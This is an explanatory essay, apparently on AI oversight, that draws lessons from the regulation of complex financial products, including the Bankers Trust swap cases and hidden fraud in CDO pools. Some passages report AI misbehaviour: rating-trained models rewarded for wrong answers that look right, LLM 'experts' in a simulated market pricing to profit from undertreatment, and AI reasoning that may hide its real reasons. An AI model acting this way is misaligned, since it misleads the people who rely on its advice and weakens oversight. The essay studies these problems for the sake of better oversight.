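# Overseeing AI advice too complex to check: lessons from the regulation of complex financial products

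## The problem of advice that its recipient cannot check

Overseeing complex advice means deciding whether to act on a recommendation that one cannot fully evaluate. Financial regulators have worked on this problem for decades, largely because buyers of some contracts had to rely on the seller's word. AI safety researchers took it up more recently, as people began getting advice from AI systems whose reasoning they could not follow.

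Suppose the treasurer of a small town asks an AI system how to lower the town's interest bill. The town owes its bondholders $20 million at a fixed 4 percent, which costs $800,000 a year. The system recommends a ten-year contract with a bank. The bank will pay the town the 4 percent owed to the bondholders. In return, the town will pay the bank 2.5 percent in the first year, and in later years 2.5 percent plus three times any rise in a short-term market interest rate. The treasurer can confirm the first-year saving of $300,000 with a calculator, but not the value of the contract over ten years. If the market rate rises by two percentage points, the town will pay 8.5 percent, or $1.7 million a year, and the estimated odds of that depend on a model of interest rates that the treasurer has never seen and could not judge.

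The treasurer is the overseer here, the person or body that must decide whether to accept advice it cannot fully evaluate (economists say "principal"). The AI system is the adviser, the party that knows more. In most of the financial cases, the adviser is a banker or broker. The contract is a swap, in which two parties exchange streams of payments, such as fixed interest for variable interest. A swap is a type of derivative, a contract whose payments depend on the price or rate of something else. Its mark-to-market value is what it would be worth if the parties closed it today. A swap on fair terms starts with a value near zero. If the town's side starts at minus $600,000, the town has in effect paid the bank $600,000 on the day of signing, although the payment won't appear on any invoice.

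Regulators have imposed several duties on sales like this one. A disclosure duty requires the seller to give the buyer specified information before the buyer decides, such as the figure of minus $600,000. A suitability duty requires an adviser to recommend only what fits the client's needs, means and understanding, which ought to rule out the triple-rate formula for a town that one bad year could ruin. A fiduciary duty, which is stricter, requires the adviser to put the client's interests before its own, so the adviser may not steer the town toward the more expensive of two suitable contracts.

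Governments have long been in the treasurer's position. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, traces the problem to 1887, when the US Congress set up an expert commission to regulate the railroads and then had to supervise work that neither legislators nor judges could easily follow. Nearly a century later, as the Supreme Court deliberated on a technical emissions dispute, Justice John Paul Stevens admitted, "When I get so confused, I go with the agency." Federal agencies now report 3,611 uses of AI, 445 of them "high-impact", so the experts courts defer to are taking advice from AI themselves.

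### Four reasons why checking fails

Sometimes the overseer lacks a fact. In 2010 the US Securities and Exchange Commission alleged that Goldman Sachs had worked with Paulson, an investor betting on a fall in prices, to choose particularly bad mortgages for a derivative named Abacus. ABN Amro and IKB Deutsche Industriebank bought slices of it without knowing how Goldman had made the selection, and lost almost $1 billion within a few months, as Arora, Barak and colleagues (2011), in *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products*, recount. The buyers were banks. On the commission's account their trouble was a missing piece of information that the seller could have supplied in a sentence. (The clients in the Bankers Trust cases of the 1990s had a similar gap, about what their swaps were currently worth.)

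An overseer may also have the facts but lack the skill to use them. A patient can look at an X-ray without knowing whether it shows a need for surgery. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) cites a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a physician or a member of a physician's family. Doctors may be healthier than other people, or warier of surgery, so needless operations may not explain the whole gap. But we would expect such a gap if some surgeons recommend surgery less often to patients who can question their advice.

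Recipients can also lack the time to check advice, even when they might understand any single part of it. In *Rethinking the financial network* (2009), Andrew Haldane, then at the Bank of England, estimated how much an investor would have to read to understand the securities at the center of the 2008 crisis. The *Columbia Journalism Review* reprinted the estimate. A simple security backed by home loans came with about 200 pages of documents. A collateralized debt obligation (CDO) pays out from a pool of loans or bonds, usually in slices that bear losses in a fixed order, and a "CDO-squared" is a CDO built from slices of other CDOs. To understand a CDO-squared fully, an investor would have had to read more than 1 billion pages, which would take about 1,900 years at a page a minute, day and night.

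AI makes the shortage of time worse. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes 75 percent or more of their new code. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield argue in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) that the volume of AI output is likely to overwhelm human overseers long before its difficulty does. In leading open-source AI projects, they found more code and fewer human review comments per line. They also quote Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." Selsam can presumably read code, so lack of skill is not the reason.

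Finally, the check may require a computation that nobody can do. Arora and colleagues illustrate this with prime numbers. Anyone can multiply 7,019 by 5,683 on paper to get 39,888,977, but recovering the two factors from the product is much harder, and for numbers thousands of digits long no known method finishes in any plausible time. A derivative could pay out only if next January's unemployment rate, rounded to a whole number, matches the last digit of a factor of some 10,000-digit number printed in the contract. The seller, who made the number by multiplying its factors, could estimate what the contract is worth, but even the most sophisticated bank could not. Nobody sells such a derivative, but Arora and colleagues show that a similar obstacle can arise in ordinary CDOs.

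It helps to distinguish these problems because fixing one can make another worse or leave it unsolved. Sending the treasurer more documents supplies missing facts but uses up scarce time. A hired specialist brings skill but can do no more with the 10,000-digit number than the treasurer can.

### Finding an answer and checking it

In the factoring example, a buyer who could never find the factors can check them almost at once by multiplying, if the seller reveals them. Many problems are similarly hard to solve but easy to check. For these problems, an overseer can safely accept an answer, after checking it, from an adviser who is far more capable and whom nobody trusts.

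A striking instance came in July 2026. A polynomial map takes in some numbers and returns the same quantity of numbers, using only addition and multiplication. Its Jacobian determinant measures how the map stretches space around each point, and wherever the determinant is not zero, one can undo the map locally. The Jacobian conjecture held that if the determinant is the same non-zero constant everywhere, one can undo the map as a whole. On July 20 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on X, in a post that Monash Lens, in *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'* (2026), describes as very casual, that this was false. The counterexample came out of work with the company's AI model Claude Fable, and it fits on a few lines:

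F(x, y, z) = ( (1+xy)³z + y²(1+xy)(4+3xy),  y + 3x(1+xy)²z + 3xy²(4+3xy),  2x − 3x²y − x³z )

Refuting the conjecture takes two checks. The first is that the determinant is constant, and a short calculation gives −2. The second, which needs only school algebra, is that two different inputs give the same output, so the map cannot be undone. The input (0, 0, −1/4) gives (−1/4, 0, 0). For (1, −3/2, 13/2), xy is −3/2 and 1+xy is −1/2, so the first output is −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4, and the other two outputs are zero. A third input, (−1, 3/2, 13/2), also gives (−1/4, 0, 0).

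The mathematician Terence Tao, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), calls the verification extremely quick but thinks that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find the map. For the determinant to be constant, 1,329 coefficients must vanish at once, while a general polynomial of degree seven in three variables has only 120 coefficients to adjust. Anyone who distrusted their own algebra could rely on *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026), which confirmed the result in the proof-checking program Isabelle and is dated the day of the announcement.

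Nobody needed to understand the answer to accept it. Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen (2026) point out in *Jacobian Conjecture* that the AI system gave no explanation. They could explain which terms appear in the map, but left their coefficients as an open problem. Tao got further by rebuilding the map from the multiplication of simpler polynomials, but had no fully satisfactory geometric explanation for why one step works. This is good news for overseers, though limited, because they can accept an answer based on a check alone only if the question allows one.

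### Credence goods

The question about the town's debt has no such check. Ten years later, the treasurer will know to the dollar what the town paid and what the old bonds would have cost, but not whether the advice was good, because luck with interest rates can make a reckless contract save money or a prudent one lose it. The outcome also won't show whether another bank would have offered the same terms for less.

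Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, introduced the term credence goods. The buyer of a credence good does not know which quality is needed, and may never learn. A driver can tell that the car runs again, but not whether it needed a new engine or a small adjustment. Goods in the older categories are easier to judge. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) gives the examples of petrol, which people know in advance, clothes, which they inspect before buying, and wine, which they find out about by drinking it.

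This is dangerous because the seller does two jobs. The mechanic diagnoses the fault and then sells the repair. Dulleck and Kerschbamer distinguish doing too little (undertreatment), doing too much (overtreatment) and billing for work not done (overcharging), and they show that the likely form of fraud depends on what the customer can verify. If a garage's customer pays only when the car runs but cannot see the work, the mechanic earns nothing by doing too little. He profits most by making the cheap repair and billing for the expensive one, since fitting the expensive part would only add to the garage's costs. If the customer can ask for the old parts back, billing for imaginary work becomes risky, and the mechanic is tempted to replace parts that were fine instead. A rule that blocks one form of cheating can push the seller into another, and a regulator who adds a single requirement should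 expect a shift of this kind.

The evidence that sellers respond to these temptations is fairly strong for medicine, where Dulleck and Kerschbamer gather several studies. The frequency of cesarean deliveries varies with the fees insurers pay for them. Other things equal, a 10 percent higher ratio of surgeons to population is associated with about 3 percent more operations. They also cite a US Department of Transportation survey estimate that more than half of car repairs were unnecessary.

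In their model, sellers have reason to post prices that make honesty profitable if customers are alike, if getting a diagnosis in effect commits a customer to the repair, and if the customer can either verify the treatment or hold the seller liable for an inadequate one. These conditions fit a town buying a swap poorly, because towns differ in what they need and it is hard to hold an adviser liable when interest rates decide the outcome. One old remedy is to split diagnosis from treatment, as countries do when they separate doctors from pharmacies so that whoever prescribes a drug earns nothing from its sale.

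Balafoutas and Kerschbamer (2020) list financial advisers among the sellers of credence goods, along with doctors, lawyers and taxi drivers. Some AI systems belong on the list too. A coding agent, like a mechanic, can both find a fault and repair it, and its user may know only that the program runs again.

### How AI researchers approach the problem

A mechanic's fee creates a motive to sell unnecessary repairs. The closest equivalent for an AI system is its training reward, the score that training teaches it to raise. Developers often derive this score from human ratings. People compare a model's answers and mark the better one, a second model learns to predict those marks, and developers train the first model to give answers that the second predicts people will prefer. This method rewards whatever the raters approve of, so when they cannot check an answer, a wrong one that looks right scores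 as well as a correct one.

Scalable oversight refers to methods that let a weaker overseer supervise an AI system that is more capable at the task. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) describes the overseers as weaker but trustworthy, and includes both people and smaller AI models among them. Researchers have not settled whether such models deserve that trust. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, treats it as a core gap that nobody has verified that AI overseers are aligned, meaning that they pursue the goals people set them. This gap already matters in practice because frontier developers use AI to oversee AI internally. But Bodkin and colleagues know of no documented case in which a frontier lab uses a published oversight protocol, such as debate, in production.

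In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a weaker judge, who weighs their arguments instead of working through the task. Proponents hope that a capable opponent's attacks will make false claims easier to recognize. One side will often be making the best case it can for a wrong answer. Researchers have run experiments on how judges cope with this, but *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) still rates the evidence for debate as primarily theoretical.

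To test a method for overseeing AI advice that its recipient cannot check, researchers need someone who knows the right answers. Such a person may not exist if the AI outperforms everyone. In 2021, Ajeya Cotra proposed a way around this called sandwiching. Researchers pick a task on which the model is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts. Non-experts oversee the model without the experts' help, and the experts then grade the result.

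The first such experiment, reported by Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, used answer keys in place of the experts. Participants chatted with an unreliable AI assistant about specialized exam questions, or about 5,000-word stories they had five minutes to read. With its help they scored about 10 percentage points above the assistant alone and up to 36 points above their own unaided results. Because the experiment had only four people per task, answering 100 questions each, and used an assistant that is long obsolete, it shows little more than that the design is workable. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) puts people who order software in everyday language, and cannot reliably verify what they receive, in the participants' role. A version for the treasurer could have town officials choose among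 contracts with an AI system's help, and derivatives traders then price what they chose.

### Why the financial record is useful, and the main doubt about it

Finance has produced results of roughly this kind for decades, though nobody designed the experiment. Buyers with little expertise took advice from capable and sometimes dishonest advisers. Courts and regulators later obtained the documents, and specialists worked out what the contracts had been worth on the day of sale, which the buyers could not have done themselves. Regulators also changed the rules repeatedly, so researchers can sometimes compare what buyers paid or lost under different rules.

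Few other fields offer as much as finance for studying this problem. Administrative law has a longer history of generalists supervising experts, and Caputo draws on it to warn that overseers who cannot judge the substance of a decision demand more and more procedure. That warning applies to finance too. A recent revision of the US standard for fine-particle pollution changed one number, but it took three years and involved 700,000 comments and a 200-page preamble. However, a court reviewing such a standard often asks only whether the agency's decision was plausible, and no later event reveals the correct number, whereas a swap has a price that a specialist can usually reconstruct.

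The main doubt about the comparison is that an AI system may not fear punishment as a banker does. A banker who misleads a town risks a fine, a lost license or prison, and where financial rules worked, they may have worked largely through fear of these penalties. Some simulations suggest that other market pressures also carry over poorly to AI. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) used language models as both the experts and the customers in a credence goods market. Even when customers could verify which treatment they received, most of the experts set prices that openly rewarded them for always giving the cheap treatment. Competition did not appear to discipline them, and the customers stayed away altogether. But competition works differently from a fine, and a court can still penalize the company behind an AI system, which can change how it trains the system.

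## Finding out what the overseer cannot see: the Bankers Trust swaps

Over nine days in April 1994, three American companies announced losses on swaps they had bought from Bankers Trust, a New York bank. The household goods maker Procter & Gamble (P&G) reported a loss of $157 million before tax. Gibson Greetings, which made cards and wrapping paper, reported a loss of $16.7 million on top of an earlier $3 million, and the paper manufacturer Mead reported $7.4 million. All three said the bank had misled them, according to The CFO's *Has 7.12%, will swap for 6mth Libor* (1999), an extract from a book on derivatives.

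Lawsuits and investigations then made public the contracts, some of the bank's internal valuations and recordings of its staff. From these we can tell which parts of the P&G and Gibson swaps the client could have checked and which it had to take on trust. P&G needed only a calculator to apply the payment formula, the part of its contract that looks hardest, but it could not work out the price of leaving the contract early.

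### A formula that P&G could check

P&G agreed to the first of its two disputed swaps on November 2, 1993. The two sides calculated interest on a notional amount of $200 million, which never changed hands. For five years the bank would pay P&G a fixed 5.30 percent. P&G would pay the commercial paper rate, at which large companies borrow for a few months, minus 0.75 percentage points. Loomis (1995), in *Untangling the derivatives mess*, valued that discount at $1.5 million a year, or 0.3 percent of P&G's annual interest bill of about $500 million.

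After the first six months P&G would also pay a "spread", which the parties would set once for the remaining four and a half years. The US District Court for the Southern District of Ohio, in *Procter & Gamble Co. v. Bankers Trust Co.* (1996), gives the formula:

spread = [98.5 × (five-year Treasury yield ÷ 5.78%) − thirty-year Treasury bond price] ÷ 100

The yield is what the US government pays to borrow for five years, and the price is per $100 of the bond's face value. When interest rates rise, the yield goes up and the bond's price goes down, and both changes increase the spread. When rates fall, the spread cannot go below zero. Sapienza's *Homework Assignment 5*, a finance exercise hosted by Northwestern University, explicitly includes this floor in the formula.

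Two sets of illustrative values, close to market rates at the time, show what P&G had agreed to. With a five-year yield of 5.0 percent and a bond price of 102.6, the first term is 98.5 × 5.0 ÷ 5.78 = 85.2. Subtracting 102.6 leaves a negative number, so the spread is zero and P&G keeps its discount. With a yield of 6.7 percent and a price of 86.8, the first term is 114.2 and the difference is 27.4. Dividing by 100 gives a spread of 0.274, or about 27 percentage points. On $200 million, that spread adds about $55 million a year to P&G's payments, compared with the $1.5 million saved by the discount.

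Rates did move that far. Loomis reports that the five-year yield rose from 5 percent in early November to 6.7 percent on May 4, 1994, the date the parties had first planned to set the spread. The thirty-year yield rose from about 6 percent to 7.3 percent.

Sapienza asks students to tabulate the spread for different pairs of yields, using a bond that pays 6.25 percent. Here is part of the completed table, in percentage points and before the 0.75-point discount. Each point costs $2 million a year.

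| Five-year yield | Thirty-year yield 6% | Thirty-year yield 7% | Thirty-year yield 8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 0 | 5.0 |
| 6% | 0 | 11.6 | 22.0 |
| 7% | 15.8 | 28.6 | 39.1 |

The zeros make the contract look safer than it was. If both yields had risen together from their November levels, the first half a percentage point would have cost P&G nothing. Beyond roughly 0.6 points, each further tenth of a point would have added about $6 million a year to its costs.

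P&G's treasury staff could have produced this table in an afternoon. *The Bankers Trust Tapes* (Holland, Himelstein and Schiller, 1995) reports that the bank later filed a transcript of an October 1993 conversation in which it apparently showed a P&G employee how to calculate the rate. The bank's defense seems fairly strong on this part of the contract.

The second swap could become costly even more abruptly. P&G signed it on February 14, 1994, ten days after the Federal Reserve began raising interest rates. It had a notional amount of about $93 million and promised total savings of about $940,000, which P&G would keep if a German interest rate, then 5.35 percent, stayed between 4.05 and 6.01 percent for a year. If the rate left that band even for a day, P&G would owe a spread of ten times the gap between 4.50 percent and the rate at the end of the year. So if the rate left the band for one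 day and then returned to 5.35 percent, P&G would owe a spread of 8.5 percentage points, or about $8 million a year. According to Loomis, the rate left the band 16 days after the contract took effect.

### An exit price that P&G could not check

P&G planned to lock in a rate before the spread date if the market turned, and said the bank had assured it that it could get an acceptable one. Loomis found such assurances in the bank's letters, but they assumed that rates would stay stable or rise only slightly. P&G also said it had asked specifically about less stable conditions, and that the bank had replied that these would make no material difference.

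The formula cannot be used to determine who was right, because it requires market rates that nobody knows before the spread date. The price of locking in depends on how far the two yields are likely to move and whether they tend to move together. The bank estimated all this with a computer model.

By P&G's account, Bankers Trust told it on February 22, 1994 that at that day's rates it would pay 4.5 percentage points above the commercial paper rate, which would add more than $40 million over the life of the contract. P&G asked for an explanation and learned that the figure came from a proprietary model. P&G had seen every term of the swap, but it alleged in its complaint that the bank was holding it to a pricing model that the bank would not disclose. It also alleged that the model's charge for leaving the swap had at times risen while interest rates were falling. This is quite possible, because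 the charge also depends on how much the market expects rates to swing, but nobody could have predicted it from the payment formula. By April 11, P&G had locked in a rate 14.12 percentage points above the commercial paper rate, which added about $28 million a year to its ordinary borrowing costs.

The size of the bank's hedges, positions meant to offset its own risk, was the one outward sign of how large the risk was. American Banker's *BT is sued for $130M by P&G in swaps deal* reported P&G's contention that the bank had taken on more than $3 billion in hedges to cover this single $200 million contract. P&G's figure is plausible, because once the spread was above zero, it rose by 17 points for every one-point rise in the five-year yield, and 17 times $200 million is $3.4 billion.

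An outsider could have built a model too. Srivastava did so for one of the two contracts in *Value-at-risk analysis of a leveraged swap*, using a fairly simple model in which one random factor drives all interest rates. Value-at-risk, a loss that a contract should exceed only rarely, came to about seven times the value of the contract, and a related measure of how bad those rare cases are came to about ten times. Srivastava already knew that the contract had failed, so the result doesn't prove that an analyst hired in 1993 would have warned against it. Still, a company of P&G's size could have paid for such an analysis before signing. It would have learned roughly how much it could lose, though not what the bank would charge to end the contract early.

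### Gibson Greetings and the seller's numbers

Gibson was a much smaller company, with a profit of $20 million in 1993, and it relied on the bank for more. In May 1991 it had borrowed $50 million at a fixed 9.33 percent. Rates then fell, and Gibson could not repay the loan early. That November it bought two ordinary swaps from Bankers Trust, each on $30 million. Under the first, Gibson paid 5.91 percent and received Libor, a rate at which banks lent to each other. Under the second, it received 7.12 percent and paid Libor. While both swaps ran, the Libor payments canceled out and Gibson was due 1.21 percent, or $363,000 a year. The first swap ended three years before the second, so from 1994 Gibson would have been betting on low rates. It closed both in July 1992 and collected $260,000.

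The next contract, the "ratio swap" of October 1992, was harder to judge. Gibson received 5.5 percent and paid Libor squared, divided by 6 percent. With Libor at 3 percent, it owed 1.5 percent, for a net gain of 4 percentage points. If Libor doubled to 6 percent, the payment would quadruple to 6 percent and Gibson would lose money. At 9 percent, it would owe 13.5 percent.

Gibson then entered into eighteen derivative transactions in the first nine months of 1993, according to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in *In the Matter of Gibson Greetings, Inc.* (1995). Six were new products, and only one of those resembled a conventional swap. The total notional amount reached $167.5 million, more than three times the debt the contracts were supposed to manage.

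The SEC found that Gibson rolled its losses into new contracts and never paid cash to end a losing one. After interest rates rose in the second quarter, for instance, it shrank one contract in exchange for worse terms on two others. In the third quarter it reduced the losses on those two by entering a $60 million "wedding band", a swap that typically gains if interest rates stay within a range and loses if they move outside it. Each exchange made Gibson's overall position worse even if rates didn't change, because the new contract included the old loss plus the bank's profit and hedging costs.

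A reliable running total might have stopped this. But Gibson's contracts did not trade on any market, and the company had neither the expertise nor the computer models to value them. It used values from the bank's sales staff to judge new trades and prepare its accounts.

Gibson twice asked the bank for valuations for its year-end accounts, and both times it received figures that differed by more than 50 percent from those on the bank's own books. The SEC's *In the Matter of Gary S. Missner* (1996) found that Missner, who handled the account, had knowingly understated the losses. The SEC's *In the Matter of Mitchell A. Vazquez* (1996) described a junior colleague who helped provide the same figures as acting "recklessly". Missner paid $100,000 and Vazquez $50,000. The SEC barred both from the industry, with Missner allowed to reapply after five years and Vazquez after four. The bank's brokerage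 arm, BT Securities, had already accepted a censure and a $10 million penalty (SEC 1994). All three settled without admitting or denying the findings, so no court tested them.

A recording of February 23, 1994 leaves little doubt about the substance, though. "We told him $8.1 million when the real number was 14", a managing director said of Gibson's losses, as quoted by Loomis. The bank planned to close the gap gradually. If the true loss grew to $16 million, it would report $11 million. If the market recovered and Gibson won back a couple of million, it would report only half a million of the gain. The reported figures would have moved in the right direction each time, so even a client who carefully compared them with market news would probably not have found the error.

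The plan failed within days as rates kept rising. The bank told Gibson on the Friday that Gibson had lost $13.8 million, and on the following Thursday that the loss had reached $17.5 million. The next day Gibson signed its 28th and 29th transactions, which capped its loss at $27.5 million, with a chance of reducing it to $3 million.

Gibson had also neglected checks it could have made. Its board had authorized only interest rate swaps related to the company's debt, and nobody set limits on the size or type of contract. Gibson did not obtain market values at the end of each quarter in 1993. The SEC held that the bank's fraud did not excuse these failures. Gibson, which had owed about $20 million, sued the bank. In November 1994 Gibson settled by paying $6.18 million to cancel its two remaining swaps, and the bank admitted no wrongdoing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit Over Derivatives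 Settled by Bankers Trust* (1994).

### The tapes

Bankers Trust routinely recorded calls about transactions, mainly to settle disputes over trades. P&G obtained 6,500 of these recordings and 300,000 pages of documents in its own lawsuit, and used them to accuse the bank of racketeering against nine clients. In one call, on the day P&G agreed to its first swap, a bank employee said the client "would never be able to know" how much the bank had made. In another, an employee said of P&G, "They understand what they did but they don't understand the leverage".

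The most useful recordings for an overseer are those that let it compare the bank's internal figure with the one the client heard. Holland and colleagues list several examples from P&G's filing. The bank allegedly told Sequa, a manufacturer, that some changes to its contract were costless, but valued them on an internal call at minus $600,000 to Sequa. Sandoz, a drug company, allegedly paid $4.2 million for a change that raised the value of its contract by $2.9 million. The packaging firm Jefferson Smurfit allegedly received $1.17 million for a position that the bank valued internally at $4.4 million. No court ruled on these claims, and Smurfit said it was not aware of any losses on derivatives with the bank.

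The bank conceded that some remarks were "irresponsible and regrettable" and said it had disciplined the people involved, but denied that the remarks proved deception. It also argued that P&G was a sophisticated client, with derivatives tied to more than $6 billion of assets, and that its executives were trying to escape blame for a bad bet. Merton Miller, a Nobel laureate in economics, took a similar view in American Banker's *P&G Settlement a Huge Victory for Derivatives*, where he called trash talk by traders "not unusual".

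Miller has a point about the talk, since a trader who boasts about fleecing a client may still have quoted a fair price. But the bank's reply doesn't explain the paired numbers, and in Gibson's case the regulators had compared the numbers themselves. The evidence is weaker for P&G. The tapes suggest that the bank's staff knew P&G had misjudged the leverage, but P&G had the formula for calculating it.

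### The ruling of May 1996

Judge John Feikens ruled on most of P&G's claims on May 9, 1996, eleven days before the trial was due to start. P&G argued that the bank owed it a fiduciary duty because P&G had trusted the bank over a long relationship and shared confidential information with it, and because the bank had presented itself as an expert that would tailor the swaps to P&G's needs and monitor them. Feikens held that even if all this was true, New York law imposed no such duty on two companies dealing at arm's length. The bank was P&G's counterparty, and its greater knowledge of swaps did not make it a fiduciary.

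Feikens also found that the bank's staff had come close to giving advice, but that P&G had formed its own view of where interest rates were heading. A footnote contrasts this with Gibson, where the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives, had found an advisory relationship, apparently because Gibson did not understand its transactions and the bank knew it. So the bank's duties when it sold similar products depended on how sophisticated the client was.

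Later in the judgment, though, Feikens ruled partly in P&G's favor. He explained that under New York law, one party can have a duty to disclose information to another, even without a fiduciary relationship, if it has superior knowledge that the other cannot readily obtain and knows that the other is acting on a mistake. He concluded that the bank had to disclose material information both before the swaps were signed and while they ran. He also read the parties' written agreement as requiring them to provide certain documents, including sensitivity tables and spreadsheets on volatility. P&G would have needed similar information to estimate an exit price itself.

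The exit price seems to satisfy the first two conditions for this duty, since the bank had the model and P&G could not get it. The jury would have decided the third, whether the bank knew that P&G was mistaken, and the recording about leverage would have been central to that question. P&G would have had to prove fraud by clear and convincing evidence, a stricter standard than is usual in civil cases.

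The parties settled that night, so no jury heard the case. P&G agreed to pay $35 million of the roughly $195 million in dispute and to give up a separate derivative, which the bank valued at about $14 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Procter & Gamble Reaches Accord With Bankers Trust*. P&G left the derivative out and said that the bank had absorbed 83 percent of the total. Including it at the bank's valuation would lower the bank's share to about 75 percent. P&G was to return or destroy its copies of the tapes, so most of its allegations remain unproven.

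### Questions for an overseer of AI advice

The town treasurer whose AI system recommends a ten-year swap would be in Gibson's position in 1992 if the same system also reported what the swap was worth and the treasurer copied that figure into the accounts. The figure could be wrong even if nobody lied. Missner knowingly understated the losses, whereas an AI system might simply base its valuation on the same mistaken view of interest rates as its recommendation. The treasurer should therefore ask who supplies the valuation, and get one from somebody who had no part in the advice. A firm offer from a second bank to take over the contract would be better than an opinion, because a bank that gets the price wrong loses its own money.

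The treasurer can work out the bad case without trusting anyone if the contract has a formula and the treasurer chooses the inputs. Under its triple-rate formula, for example, the town would pay $2.9 million a year if the market rate rose by four percentage points. P&G was reassured partly by letters in which the bank had chosen the inputs. Much AI advice comes without a formula. An overseer who asks an AI system what could go wrong with a plan to reorganize a department will get a list that may omit the case that matters.

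Clients also benefit from asking, before they sign, what it would cost to reverse the decision the next day. A settlement with the Federal Reserve required Bankers Trust to tell clients with highly leveraged contracts what these were worth, daily if they wished. Loomis noticed that, as a side effect, the exit price on the second day roughly reveals what the bank earned on the first if the market has been quiet. Most AI advice has no exit price in dollars, but the difficulty of undoing what it recommends still indicates how much checking it deserves. A program change that a team can undo in a minute needs less checking than deleting a town's tax records.

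It is hardest to find out whether the adviser's internal assessment matches the one it gives. Bankers Trust needed realistic values for its own accounts, so its books held a better number for the SEC to find. An AI system has no such books, and its written reasoning may not show its real reasons. But the treasurer can open a new session, describe the same contract as if the bank were asking, and request its value, a test that would hardly have worked on a salesman. One side's gain is the other's loss, so the two answers should add up to about zero. If the system tells the town that the swap is worth nothing to either side, and tells the bank that it is worth $600,000, at least one answer is wrong. Matching answers would be weaker evidence, since a system with a poor model of interest rates could give both sides the same wrong value.

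## When full information is not enough: the limits of computation

Bankers Trust had a pricing model that P&G lacked and an honest valuation that Gibson lacked. A disclosure rule could have given each company what it was missing. *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products*, by Arora, Barak, Brunnermeier and Ge, analyzes a sale in which disclosure would not help. The buyer sees the full contents of every product, uses the right statistical model and owns the fastest computers available. A dishonest seller can still cheat, because finding the fraud appears to take more computation than any machine could do.

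### How to hide bad loans in plain sight

The analysis starts with used cars. Suppose a working car is worth $1,000 and one car in five is a "lemon", which looks fine but is worth nothing. A buyer who can't tell them apart will pay at most $800. The owner of a good car will refuse that price unless having cash now is worth an extra $200 to them, and this $200 is called the lemon cost.

Pooling loans normally reduces the problem that arises when a bank knows more about its loans than buyers do. The bank can combine the loans, sell the safest claim on the pool and keep the riskiest, which also signals its confidence in the loans. The economist Peter DeMarzo showed in 2005 that this works well for a single pool. Arora and colleagues ask what happens when a bank has so many loans that it must build many pools and can choose which loans go into each.

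In their simplest model, the loans fall into classes, such as loans to New Jersey borrowers with similar credit scores. A loan from a good class defaults with probability one half (an unrealistic rate that keeps the arithmetic easy), and every loan from a bad class defaults. The bank knows which classes are bad, but the buyer knows only roughly how many there are. The bank draws each pool's loans from different classes and publishes the complete list of loans in each pool. For each pool, it then sells a product that pays a fixed sum, or nothing if too many of the loans default.

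Suppose a product is backed by a pool of 100 loans and fails if more than 60 default. With no bad loans, we expect 50 defaults, and the chance of failure is about 2 percent. With 10 bad loans it is about 12 percent, and with 20 it is about 46 percent. The second ten bad loans raise the risk far more than the first ten, so the bank gains by concentrating them. If two pools hold ten bad loans each, the expected number of failures is about 0.25. Moving all twenty into one pool raises it to about 0.47, although the bank has sold the same loans.

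The trick is easier to hide in larger pools, because a smaller share of bad loans has the same effect. The number of defaults among 100 good loans typically differs from 50 by about 5, so 20 bad loans, a fifth of the pool, raise the average number of defaults by two typical deviations. In a pool of 10,000 loans, the typical deviation is 50, so 200 bad loans, only 2 percent of the pool, have the same effect.

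### A search that no buyer could finish

A buyer with unlimited computing power could detect this, even without knowing which classes are bad. If the bank had filled the pools at random, it would be extremely unlikely that some group of classes appeared together far too often in some group of pools. The buyer only has to check that no such group exists.

Here is a small version with six pools and eight classes, A to H, of which B, E and G are bad. An x means the pool contains a loan from that class.

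```
             Bad loans spread out      Bad loans concentrated
             A B C D E F G H           A B C D E F G H
Pool 1       x x . x . x . .           x . x x . x . .
Pool 2       . x x . x . . x           . x x . x . x .
Pool 3       x . x . . x x .           x . x . . x . x
Pool 4       . . . x x . x x           . x . x x . x .
Pool 5       . x x . . x x .           . x . . x . x x
Pool 6       x . . x x . . x           x . . x . x . x
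```

On the right, pools 2, 4 and 5 each contain all three bad classes. Simple totals don't reveal this, because on both sides every pool has four loans and every class appears three times. Computer scientists would draw the same information as a graph, with a dot for each class, a dot for each pool, and a line wherever a pool contains a loan from a class. The bank's trap is a set of dots with unusually many lines between them, called a dense subgraph. The planted dense subgraph problem is to tell a random graph from one in which somebody has hidden such a set.

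With eight classes, a person can find the trap by eye. *Intractability of Financial Derivatives*, a post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, describes a case with 1,000 products built from 1,000 classes. If 100 of those classes are bad, more than 10^139 different sets of 100 could be the bad ones. A computer that tested a trillion sets a second would need more than 10^127 seconds to test them all, and the universe is less than 10^18 seconds old.

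A quicker test than trying every set is to count how many classes each pair of pools has in common, since two tampered pools tend to overlap more than two random ones. Arora and colleagues examine this test and several more powerful ones, and find a range of trap sizes that none of them would detect but that would still cost the buyer money. In a comment on the CITP post, Barak pointed out that in practice people ran only random simulations of defaults, which would miss a planted trap.

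### What the trap costs

To put a price on the trap, Arora and colleagues define two quantities. Let *n* be the expected number of bad classes and 2*n* the most that the buyer thinks possible. Then:

lemon cost = expected payout with no bad classes − expected payout with 2*n* bad classes, placed as harmfully as the pools allow

cost of complexity = lemon cost of tampered pools − lemon cost of random pools, for the worst tampering that no feasible computation can detect

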